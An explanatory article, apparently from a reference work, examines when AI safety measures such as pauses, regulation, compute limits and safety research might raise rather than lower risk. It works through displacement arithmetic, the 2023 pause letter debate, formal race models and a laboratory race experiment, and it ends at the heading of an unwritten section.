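# When AI safety measures increase the risks they are meant to reduce

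## What it means for a safety measure to backfire

AI safety measures are steps that governments, companies and campaigners take to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes serious harm. They include export controls on computer chips, street protests, a company's decision to delay its own products, and laws that require testing. Many work by slowing or constraining frontier developers, which are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day.

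A safety measure backfires when it leaves the risk it targets higher than that risk would have been otherwise. For example, slowing one developer leaves the others free to carry on, and total risk may rise if researchers, money or political goodwill then move to a less cautious actor (a developer, supplier or state that accepts more risk for each unit of AI development). Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the measure, and comparing risk before and after the measure can mislead. AI systems may be more dangerous a year after a law passes simply because the technology has improved, even if the law helped.

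### Outcomes short of backfire

Some safety measures have little effect, such as a law requiring tests that every large developer already runs. The AI governance researcher Zach Stein-Perlman notes in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* that such a law would not slow the leading companies, but would not make them much safer either.

Other measures cause displacement, which is when activity stops in one place and reappears in another. The displacement rate is the share that reappears. If a country stops ten large training runs and four of them start again abroad, the rate is 40%, and six runs have been prevented. Whether the country has made matters worse depends on how much more dangerous the four runs are abroad.

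A measure may also lower the risk but have other drawbacks, such as lost revenue or delays to useful products. Manheim (2023) argues in *What's in a Pause?* for an international moratorium on dangerous models but grants that "acting too soon is costly". People can reasonably disagree about whether such drawbacks are too great, but that is a separate question from whether the measure increased the risk.

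A government can often fix an ineffective rule by tightening it, but tightening a rule that backfires may do more damage.

### Talent, capital and legitimacy

Three things can move from a cautious actor to a less cautious one.

If one country forbids training large models, researchers and engineers there can take remote jobs with laboratories in countries that allow it. The machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose predicted in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that the people who left would be the least safety-conscious.

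Capital here means investment, revenue and computing power. For example, a company might turn down a profitable contract because it considers the intended use unsafe. A rival could then sign the contract and gain both the revenue and the investors it attracts.

Legitimacy is a group's or idea's standing with the public and with officials. For example, after a protest group blockades an AI company's office, a legislator who used to meet safety researchers may start taking advice from industry lobbyists instead. Researchers who study social movements call one version of this the radical flank effect, the influence of a movement's extreme groups on support for its moderates. Legitimacy is harder to measure than staff or dollars, and it can shift even when no work visibly moves elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how US officials came to treat AI safeguards as a threat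 to American technological leadership. At an AI summit in Paris, Vice President Vance argued that too many rules could destroy the AI industry early in its growth.

### Break-even displacement

Simple arithmetic shows how much displacement can occur before a measure backfires. The calculation is deliberately simplified to help sort cases, and none of the writers discussed in this section uses it in this form.

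Suppose a measure removes an amount of work A from a developer whose work carries risk c per unit. That lowers the total risk by Ac. A share d of the work then reappears at developers whose work carries risk u per unit, which adds Adu. The net change in risk is

A(du − c).

The change is positive, and the measure backfires, only if d is greater than c/u. That ratio is the break-even displacement rate.

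If a safety measure stops 100 units of work that each carry 1 point of risk, it removes 100 points. But some of that work may move to others who do it at twice the risk. If 30 units move, they add back 60 points, so the measure still lowers total risk by 40. If 50 units move, total risk is unchanged. If 70 units move, total risk is 40 points higher than without the measure.

| Recipient's risk per unit, compared with the restrained developer's | Break-even displacement |
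|---|---|
| The same | 100% |
| 1.25 times | 80% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 4 times | 25% |

Evidence that some work moved to a careless competitor does not by itself show that a measure backfired. In the 30% case, the work that moved went to firms twice as reckless, and the measure still reduced total risk. When the recipients are only slightly less careful, nearly all of the work has to move before total risk rises.

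The formula includes only work that moves, but rivals may also speed up. Belrose expected governments outside a pause to promote AI investment to leap ahead. This would add new work to whatever had moved, and the new work could exceed the amount that the measure stopped. The formula also treats risk as proportional to work, although much may depend on who reaches a dangerous capability first, which is a question for formal race models.

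The formula also leaves out the value of a lead. A careful developer that is well ahead can use some of its lead for testing, and a state that is ahead may have more bargaining power. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China could set up a protocol on AI safety only because the United States held the lead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). That is one official's reading of a negotiation, but if he is right, a measure that used up the lead would do harm that the formula doesn't count.

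Later political effects are missing too, and they could go in either direction. Stein-Perlman asks whether the United States would repeal a strict rule once it saw its lead shrinking, and whether domestic regulation would make China more or less willing to join an agreement. He also points out that some restrictions, such as limits on publishing research or sharing trained models, would slow foreign developers who build on American work, reducing activity both in the United States and abroad.

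### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to a law, a protest, a resignation or an export ban:

1. What did the people behind the measure want to reduce?
2. What moved (talent, capital or legitimacy), and how much of it?
3. Was the recipient less cautious than the actor who lost it?
4. Did the shift outweigh the reduction?

Records can often settle the first three, at least roughly. Job histories show where staff went, sales figures show where customers went, and published safety policies and test results give some idea of how careful the recipient is.

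The fourth question is much harder. Answering it requires the displacement rate, which depends on what would have happened without the measure, and the ratio between the two levels of risk, which nobody has measured for AI developers. Small disagreements about that ratio can change the answer. If 60% of the work moves, the measure has backfired if the recipient is twice as risky, but has lowered the risk if the recipient is 1.25 times as risky. A single episode has no comparison group, and some of the displacement may take years to appear. Answering the question therefore usually requires evidence from outside the case, such as displacement rates in other industries.

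### The 2023 pause letter

The argument that AI safety measures backfire became prominent in 2023, in response to a proposal for a pause. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to agree on shared safety protocols. The institute lists 31,810 signatures.

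The open letter's drafters had considered that a pause might shift the work to other developers. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to "include all key actors", and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. If everyone capable of the work pauses, it cannot move elsewhere. When critics asked whether other countries would catch up, the Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause concerned a very small pool of developers and that six months was too short for others to catch up.

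No pause followed, and few of the people involved had expected one. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed 143 people, most of them among the letter's first signatories, and received 37 contributions. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, but Max Tegmark, the institute's president, gave a similar account. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down. In terms of the three channels, he was trying to make caution more legitimate.

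Companies accelerated in the six months after the letter, and Gizmodo's *Everything That's Happened in AI Since Open Letter* (2023) joked that the "so-called pause was more like a firing gun". But the race was already under way, so the acceleration is weak evidence that the letter backfired. Microsoft's chief executive had announced the race when he launched the company's AI search engine, and Google had gone onto an emergency footing. Peter Reiner, who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec in an interview that he believed it gave companies some cover for being cautious, but admitted that nobody could know whether they would have rushed even faster without it. There is no sign that staff or money left a careful developer because of the letter. It probably had little or no effect on training and some effect on public debate. Tegmark credits it with prompting hearings in the Senate,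 but he is not a neutral judge of its effect on the debate.

### The argument that a pause would backfire

Belrose argued in a September 2023 essay that a government-enforced pause on AI development would raise the risk of catastrophe. The essay, published during a debate week on the online Effective Altruism Forum, gave three reasons. A pause would limit alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, to models no stronger than GPT-4. It would make a sudden jump in capability more likely. It would also push research underground and into countries with looser rules.

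Only the last of these is displacement. The argument about sudden jumps concerns hardware overhang. If chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years during a pause in training, it rises 16-fold in ten years. Once the pause ends, developers can use all of that improvement at once, which leaves safety researchers less time to notice and correct faults. A pause could backfire in this way even if no researchers or money moved to another country.

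Belrose expected a pause to lead to illegal laboratories that rent computing power abroad, less careful researchers moving away, and governments outside the pause investing opportunistically. She assumed that a realistic pause would not be international, and that AI would keep improving in the remaining countries "at a steady but somewhat reduced pace". Since this allows for some slowing, her conclusion holds only if the relocated work is much more dangerous or if one of the other mechanisms accounts for much of the added risk. She did not estimate how much work would move or how much riskier it would become, and she acknowledged that parts of her picture were probably wrong. In a later note, she said she would oppose even a successful global pause, because enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

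In his reply, Manheim accepted the displacement argument but still wanted a moratorium. He agreed that a halt by one company or country "differentially advantages the least responsible actors", but his conclusion was the opposite of Belrose's. He argued that countries should build a multilateral regime and immediately pass laws that would ban the training of systems larger than GPT-4 from 2025 unless an international body had reviewed them.

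Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of human extinction from AI, disputed the premise about caution. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023) he wrote that, to a first approximation, it does not matter whether responsible or irresponsible organisations build smarter-than-human AI first, because nobody knows how to make it safe. In the formula this sets u roughly equal to c. Break-even displacement is then 100%, so moving the work elsewhere can cancel the benefit of a pause but cannot increase the risk. Anyone who thinks careful developers have a real chance of making such AI safe will set u well above c and worry far more about where the work goes.

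In the comments, Manheim doubted that a pause of six months or two years would help. Bensinger answered that if smarter-than-human AI is only three years away, alignment research will fail either way, so even six extra months are worth having because governments might step in. Manheim replied that he would rather have a 50% chance of controlling AI with three years of steady progress than a 10% chance with a two-year pause followed by only 18 months of progress. The pause in his example delays dangerous AI by six months overall but halves the time researchers have to work with advancing systems. The percentages are illustrative, and Manheim granted that someone almost certain of disaster could sensibly prefer the extra six months.

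By 2026 the argument had spread from pauses to safety research. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026), a forum post, assumes that without regulation only cautious companies adopt the new safeguards researchers recommend. It argues that those companies then slow down and investors favour their reckless competitors, which take the lead. The post contains no data on any of these steps. It lists reasons for doubt, including that business customers may prefer safer suppliers and that reckless companies may suffer failures that set them back.

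In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presents the statement as a successor to the pause letter. The institute had argued that a pause would be too short for rivals to catch up. That argument doesn't apply to a ban with no end date, so the case for the ban depends more on who takes part.

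Most advocates accept this. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mocks opponents who keep attacking a unilateral pause when the leading campaigners are asking for a treaty that China would also sign. Such a treaty would directly reduce the displacement rate, because work would have fewer places to move to. It is unclear whether governments can get one. Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, 2026).

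## Formal models of AI races and partial regulation

Whether a safety measure backfires depends largely on how competitors respond to it. Economists and AI researchers study those responses with formal models, which are simplified mathematical descriptions of a race. A model specifies the competitors, the choices open to each, and what each stands to gain or lose. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own choice. By adding a firm or a rule and solving the model again, the modeller can compare the same race with and without the measure, which is impossible with real cases. The results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Two models can give different results for the same measure because they differ in a single assumption.

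### More teams and better-informed teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents an early model that later papers often cite. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

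A team values building a successful AI at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, not even its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The team stops lowering its safety level when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

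Adding teams raises that probability. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own carelessness, while the advantage it gains by skimping on safety stays the same.

Information also raises the risk. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
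|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks. If every team's capability is public, the leader can see how close the second team is, and it drops precautions when the gap is small.

There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little.

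If the model is right, breaking up a large laboratory or making laboratories publish how capable their systems are could increase the risk these measures are meant to reduce. But each team in the model chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continually, and in their model secrecy increases the risk. A firm that can hide a new AI model for some time before releasing it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking a mutual slowdown more tempting. Whether disclosure helps therefore depends on whether competitors can use the information to hold each other to a slower pace.

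### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

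*Existential Risk and the AGI Race*, a seminar version of the work that Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026) presented in April, gives more of the set-up. The time each firm needs to finish the race is random. The chance of catastrophe depends on how much the winner favoured speed over safety. If a catastrophe occurs, every firm suffers a large loss; otherwise, the winner takes a prize.

If the industry's total resources stay fixed but are divided among more firms, each firm has less to spend and less influence over who wins, which weakens its incentive to race. But a firm suffers the consequences of its own haste only if it wins, and more rivals make winning less likely. On balance, the industry moves faster, AGI arrives sooner, and a catastrophe on arrival becomes more likely.

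In this model, unlike in the break-even formula, moving work to equally careful firms can raise total risk, because all firms put a larger share of their resources into speed once there are more of them. A measure that scattered a leading company's staff and computing power across several start-ups could therefore raise total risk, even if the start-ups were no more reckless than the company to begin with.

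The model also has a critical number of firms, above which a firm's expected value from AGI being built turns from positive to negative, yet firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different method, which treats building AGI as an investment that firms can make now or later, and describes a similar situation that it calls the "suicide region". As a remedy, it proposes making companies liable for harm from unsafe deployment. It also warns that verifying each other's research would slow the race at first but make the final stage, when one firm might break away, less stable.

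The critical number decides what happens when a government limits resources such as computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Their effect on the probability of catastrophe once AGI arrives changes sign:

- With few firms, extra resources lower that probability, because firms put more into safety as well as speed. Restricting resources raises it.
- With many firms, extra resources raise that probability, and restricting them lowers it.

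Impatience is one possible cause of such a switch. A firm that expects to gain from AGI wants it soon. If the whole industry has more resources, AGI will come soon anyway, so the firm can shift effort into safety. A firm that expects to lose from AGI wants to put it off, but when well-funded rivals are about to build it, holding back delays it very little, so the firm may as well try to win.

In a market with few firms, a limit on computing power would thus delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrived. Whether that counts as backfire depends on how much safer the world could become in the extra time, for example through research outside the racing firms or through new laws. The result matters in practice because few firms work at the frontier of AI, but nobody has measured the critical number of firms. Dziuda suggested combining limits on the number of competitors with support for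 those that remain.

### Whether rivals slow down too

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down as well, and every firm can end up better off. Competitors have less need to rush because a slower rival is less likely to win, and they have less to fear from losing to a careful rival than to a reckless one. This result differs from the usual argument against unilateral restraint, which is that rivals will carry on or even speed up.

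This result rests on assumptions that a real race may not satisfy:

- Rivals believe the commitment. A firm that could quietly resume at full speed would give them no reason to change course.
- Every firm expects to suffer from a catastrophe, whoever causes it. A competitor that dismisses the danger has nothing to be cautious about.
- The firms are alike. None of them is more reckless by temperament, and none is waiting outside the market for an opening.
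- Each firm keeps its resources. Engineers, customers and investors do not leave the firm that slows down for a firm that does not.

People who expect restraint to backfire usually deny the last two, so the result does not refute the displacement argument. It shows that competition alone is not enough for the argument, which also requires displacement or a rival with different beliefs. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita note that countries have a further motive, to stop a rival country from winning. The result is therefore a weaker guide to competition between the United States and China than to competition between two American companies.

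Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives an exact condition for rivals to slow down. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out all their businesses. If they survive, each has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth Π, with better odds the earlier it finishes. When one of N similar laboratories slows down slightly, the others slow down too if

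Π/B > N(N − 2),

and speed up if the ratio is smaller.

With two laboratories, the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows. With three, slowing requires the prize to be worth more than three times the rest of a laboratory's business. This threshold rises to eight times with four laboratories and fifteen times with five.

Two opposing incentives explain the formula. When a competitor drops back, a laboratory becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and a reason to slow down. But in a field of three or more, its chance of winning is still below one half, and the closer that chance gets to one half, the more an extra month's lead raises it, which is a reason to speed up. A large prize strengthens the incentive to slow down, while a smaller prize or a crowded field favours speeding up.

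Even when rivals do slow down, they do so only partially. Gan fitted the model to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The numbers illustrate the scenario and are not estimates of real risk. When the three companies race, they take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If the common rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the chance is 47%. One company adopting the slower pace alone lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than the same rule imposed on all three.

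The gap between racing and coordination is large because a laboratory that delays another month gives up some of its chance at the prize, while most of the safety benefit goes to others. In Gan's calibration, a racing laboratory accepts another month only if the delay reduces the accumulated hazard by about 0.083. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

Fudenberg and Koh show how far the outcome can depend on expectations. Their two firms choose a speed between zero and one at every moment, while a safety threshold (the capability level that society can handle) rises at a fixed speed g. When the more advanced firm goes beyond the threshold, both face a risk of disaster. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, summarised in one number, the effective hazard:

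- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown, because racing pays better.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to the safe pace are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, and keeping to the safe pace is.

One of their examples sets α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1.0 and gives the race an effective hazard of 0.9. If a firm with a small lead slows to the safe pace and its rival does the same after catching up, both stay safe from then on. With the same firms and technology but a rival that races regardless, pausing earns the leader a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once, so it would rather not pause.

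Anthropic slowed down alone in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model. In these models, the effect of such a move depends mainly on how many rivals the company has, how much they fear a catastrophe, and whether they can check that it has really slowed down. None of the models includes staff or customers switching between companies.

A slowdown can also backfire when everyone complies. In Gan's model, delay helps because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability. Without that learning, a slower transition only means more time with dangerous systems, so racing laboratories would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require it. Belrose's objection that a pause would leave safety researchers stuck with old models is also about how much they would learn during a delay.

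### A weak rule on companies that build applications

The race models treat each developer as a single company that does everything, but many AI products involve at least two companies. One makes a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A law can place safety duties on either company or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak duty on only the company adapting the model can leave the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

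In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number. The model maker moves first and raises safety from zero to a base level b, at a cost of c₀b². The application builder then raises it to a final level f, at a cost of c₁(f − b)². Safer products earn more revenue, r × f, which the two companies split in fixed shares. Either company can walk away and earn nothing, in which case there is no product.

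As an illustration, take r = 1, an equal split, and both cost coefficients equal to 0.5. These are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not estimates for any real company. The payoffs are then

maker: 0.5f − 0.5b²

builder: 0.5f − 0.5(f − b)².

The model is easiest to solve from the last move, which is the builder's. Each extra unit of safety brings the builder 0.5 in revenue but costs more than the last, so the builder stops after adding 0.5, where the cost of a little more safety equals the revenue from it. The maker can predict this. Its own effort also brings in 0.5 per unit, so it too stops at 0.5. Final safety is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and each company earns 0.5 in revenue minus 0.125 in costs, or 0.375.

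Now suppose a regulator requires the builder to deliver a final safety level of at least 0.9, which the product already exceeds. The maker now knows that the product will reach 0.9 even if the maker does nothing. If it does nothing, the builder must supply the whole 0.9, at a cost of 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405. The builder's revenue is 0.45, so it still makes 0.045 and stays in business. The maker collects 0.45 and spends nothing, which beats the 0.375 it earned before. It therefore cuts its effort from 0.5 to zero, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9. A partial cut would be worse for the maker, because any effort of up to 0.4 leaves final safety at 0.9 and only saves the builder money.

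The table gives the same calculation for several rules.

| Minimum required | Maker's effort | Builder's effort | Final safety | Maker's payoff | Builder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Builder 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Builder 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.045 |
| Builder 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.595 | 0.000 |
| Maker 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.370 | 0.425 |
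| Maker 0.6 and builder 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

With these numbers, a floor on the builder between 0.75 and 1.0 backfires. Below 0.75, the maker earns more by keeping up its effort, and the rule changes nothing. Above 1.0, the rule is strict enough to raise safety, but at 1.2 the maker leaves nearly all the work to the builder, whose profit falls to zero.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form and any fixed revenue split that gives both companies something, some safety floor on the builder below the unregulated level will reduce safety. The range of harmful floors is wider, and the loss of safety larger, when the maker takes a larger share of the revenue. They also simulated one maker and three builders, with performance as a second attribute. A floor on the builders alone lowered safety for two of the three products and in total.

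### Why binding both companies helps

Without a rule, both companies do too little safety work even by their own standards, because each pays the full cost of its work and receives only half of the revenue that work brings in. If each contributed 0.6, each would earn 0.42 instead of 0.375.

The maker and the builder cannot reach this outcome by promising to contribute more. Suppose they agree to contribute 0.6 each. Once the maker has done so, the builder earns more by contributing only 0.5. The maker is then left with 0.37, less than it would have had without the deal. The maker can foresee this, so it does not contribute the extra 0.1.

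Setting minimum safety levels of 0.6 for the maker's model and 1.2 for the final product removes the problem, because the maker can no longer leave the work to a builder who stops early. Safety rises by a fifth, and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some companies ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita made a similar point to UChicago Harris about race models, in which a common rule frees firms from the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

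In this model, regulation backfires because the AI developer leaves safety work to a partner whom the law obliges to do it. No staff or customers move to a less cautious actor, so evidence about displacement would not detect the effect. An investigator would need to check whether developers reduced their own safety testing after a law placed duties on their customers.

Several features of real markets could weaken the effect. The formal model has only one base-model maker, so the builder cannot switch to a supplier that does more of the safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which companies that use a model bear safety-related costs, so a provider can charge them more for access to a safer one. Competition among those companies generally leads to more investment in safety. A builder facing a strict duty might likewise pay extra for a safer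 base model, whereas Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue split before the work begins. Liability and reputation could also give a model maker reasons to keep testing. However, some faults are much harder to fix after the base model is finished. The lost effort would then matter more than it does in the formal model, which assumes a unit of safety is equally good whoever supplies it.

### When regulating a race helps

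Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask whether safety rules are worth having in every race. In their model, developers can follow safety procedures or skip them. Skipping them makes a developer s times faster, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

When the race is short and the final prize far outweighs any earnings along the way, the result depends on two comparisons. The first is between two developers both taking precautions and both skipping them, with the prize shared in either case. If both skip precautions, they finish s times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. They do better by both being safe if s(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently if p > 1 − 1/s.

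The other comparison is about which strategy spreads. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour has an added attraction. Safe behaviour spreads only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times faster, the boundaries are 33% and 78%:

| Probability of a setback | What happens without rules | Effect of requiring safety |
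|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Developers choose safety by themselves | None |
| Between 33% and 78% | Developers skip safety, though all would gain if nobody did | Helpful |
| Below 33% | Developers skip safety, and all gain from the speed | Potentially harmful |

In long races, where the prize is far off and regular earnings matter more, safe developers tend to do better even without rules, and under some conditions Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking.

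The harm in the bottom row of the table is lost benefit. A rule that forces developers to be careful in a low-risk race makes them slower and poorer, but it does not cause more setbacks, so it does not backfire. Han and colleagues report that their results still hold if the racers share the setback among themselves, but their calculation of benefit leaves out people outside the race who would suffer from an accident. Including them would make rules worthwhile at lower probabilities of a setback.

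The model is still useful for judging partial regulation because it shows that a rule's effect depends on two quantities regulators seldom know: the probability of a setback and the speed gained by ignoring that risk. A regulator who misjudges them may use up political goodwill on a rule that changes nothing.

### Safer technology and bolder rivals

Competitors also respond to measures other than laws. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing to deploy a technology that could harm them both. In each period a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster.

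Safety research makes any given version of an AI system less dangerous, but it also makes the more powerful version more attractive, so a state that had held back may now deploy it. Economists call this risk compensation. For illustration, suppose the weaker version carries a 2% risk of disaster and the powerful one 20%, and a state chooses the weaker. Researchers then halve the risk of the powerful version to 10%. If the state now considers that acceptable and switches, the risk rises from 2% to 10%. After that, the state has no riskier version to switch to, so every further improvement reduces the risk. If researchers reduce the powerful version's risk to 1%, the state is safer than it was at the start.

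Oddly, this means that safety research is more likely to help bitter rivals than friendlier ones. Bitter rivals deploy the most powerful version early, while it is still quite dangerous. Friendlier rivals hold back for longer, so a modest safety improvement is more likely to lead them to deploy something riskier. Enmity itself either raises the risk in this model or leaves it unchanged.

Stafford and colleagues also find that the danger depends on how far apart the competitors are. A state that is far behind has little hope of winning, so it does not gamble. When enmity is high, a capable state that is somewhat behind cuts corners because it cannot win otherwise, and the leader may take more risks in response. In that situation, the danger falls if the state behind catches up. When enmity is moderate or the state behind is weak, catching up makes the race more dangerous. A measure meant to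 hold a rival back, such as an export control on chips, could therefore reduce or raise risk, depending on how far back it holds the rival and how hostile the two states are.

In Gan's calculations, faster racing cancels some of the benefit of better safety research, but most of it remains. If safety research became 25% more productive and laboratories did not change their behaviour, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing laboratories respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

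The same thing happens with a rule that covers safety work but not speed. Requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, even though the laboratories raise the share they use for research as far as the rule permits. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord can lower the risk but does not slow the race.

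Fudenberg and Koh's model gives more reason for optimism, because faster safety progress makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. It raises the safe pace, so a firm gives up less growth by keeping to it. The model by Stafford and colleagues has a single deployment decision, so it cannot include this kind of continuing restraint. Safety research seems to increase total risk only when an actor was holding back mainly because the technology was dangerous. Developers already racing at full speed have little room to offset safety gains by taking more risk.

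### A laboratory race

The models assume that competitors respond to each other in calculated ways. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people behave in such a race, using the choices of 338 people recruited online. Han had funding from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

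Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately: 2.4 units rather than 1 against a safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of ending it. The company that had gone further won 100 units, and tied companies split the prize.

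Unsafe choices also put a company's own earnings at risk. If it won or tied, it could still suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of the company's choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. Participants could see both companies' progress, earnings, accumulated risk and latest choices.

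The stakes differed greatly between the three versions. Over a race of average length, two participants who always played Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always played Unsafe could expect about 61 each when the maximum risk was 10%, but only about 7 when it was 90%, assuming they split the prize.

The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. Participants did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they often chose it even at 90%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

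The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals' previous choices. For a participant who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

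The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which the study's title refers to, is weaker. When both companies had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). But when participants had just played Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that a lead made them slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so another experiment would need to confirm the results.

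The comparison between rivals' choices is not strong evidence of cause and effect either, because each person's choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far. Fernández Domingos and Han say their estimates describe associations. Every participant also faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone.

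The laboratory game gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, and that people sometimes keep taking risks when the expected loss to themselves is high. It cannot show how often companies do so, because companies have boards, lawyers, regulators and reputations, and their races last for years and involve more than two competitors. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, while the argument that safety measures can backfire concerns harm to everyone. And no participant could announce a slower pace and be held to it, so the experiment does not show whether real competitors would follow a firm that committed to slowing down.

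## Experiments on how radical activists affect support for moderates

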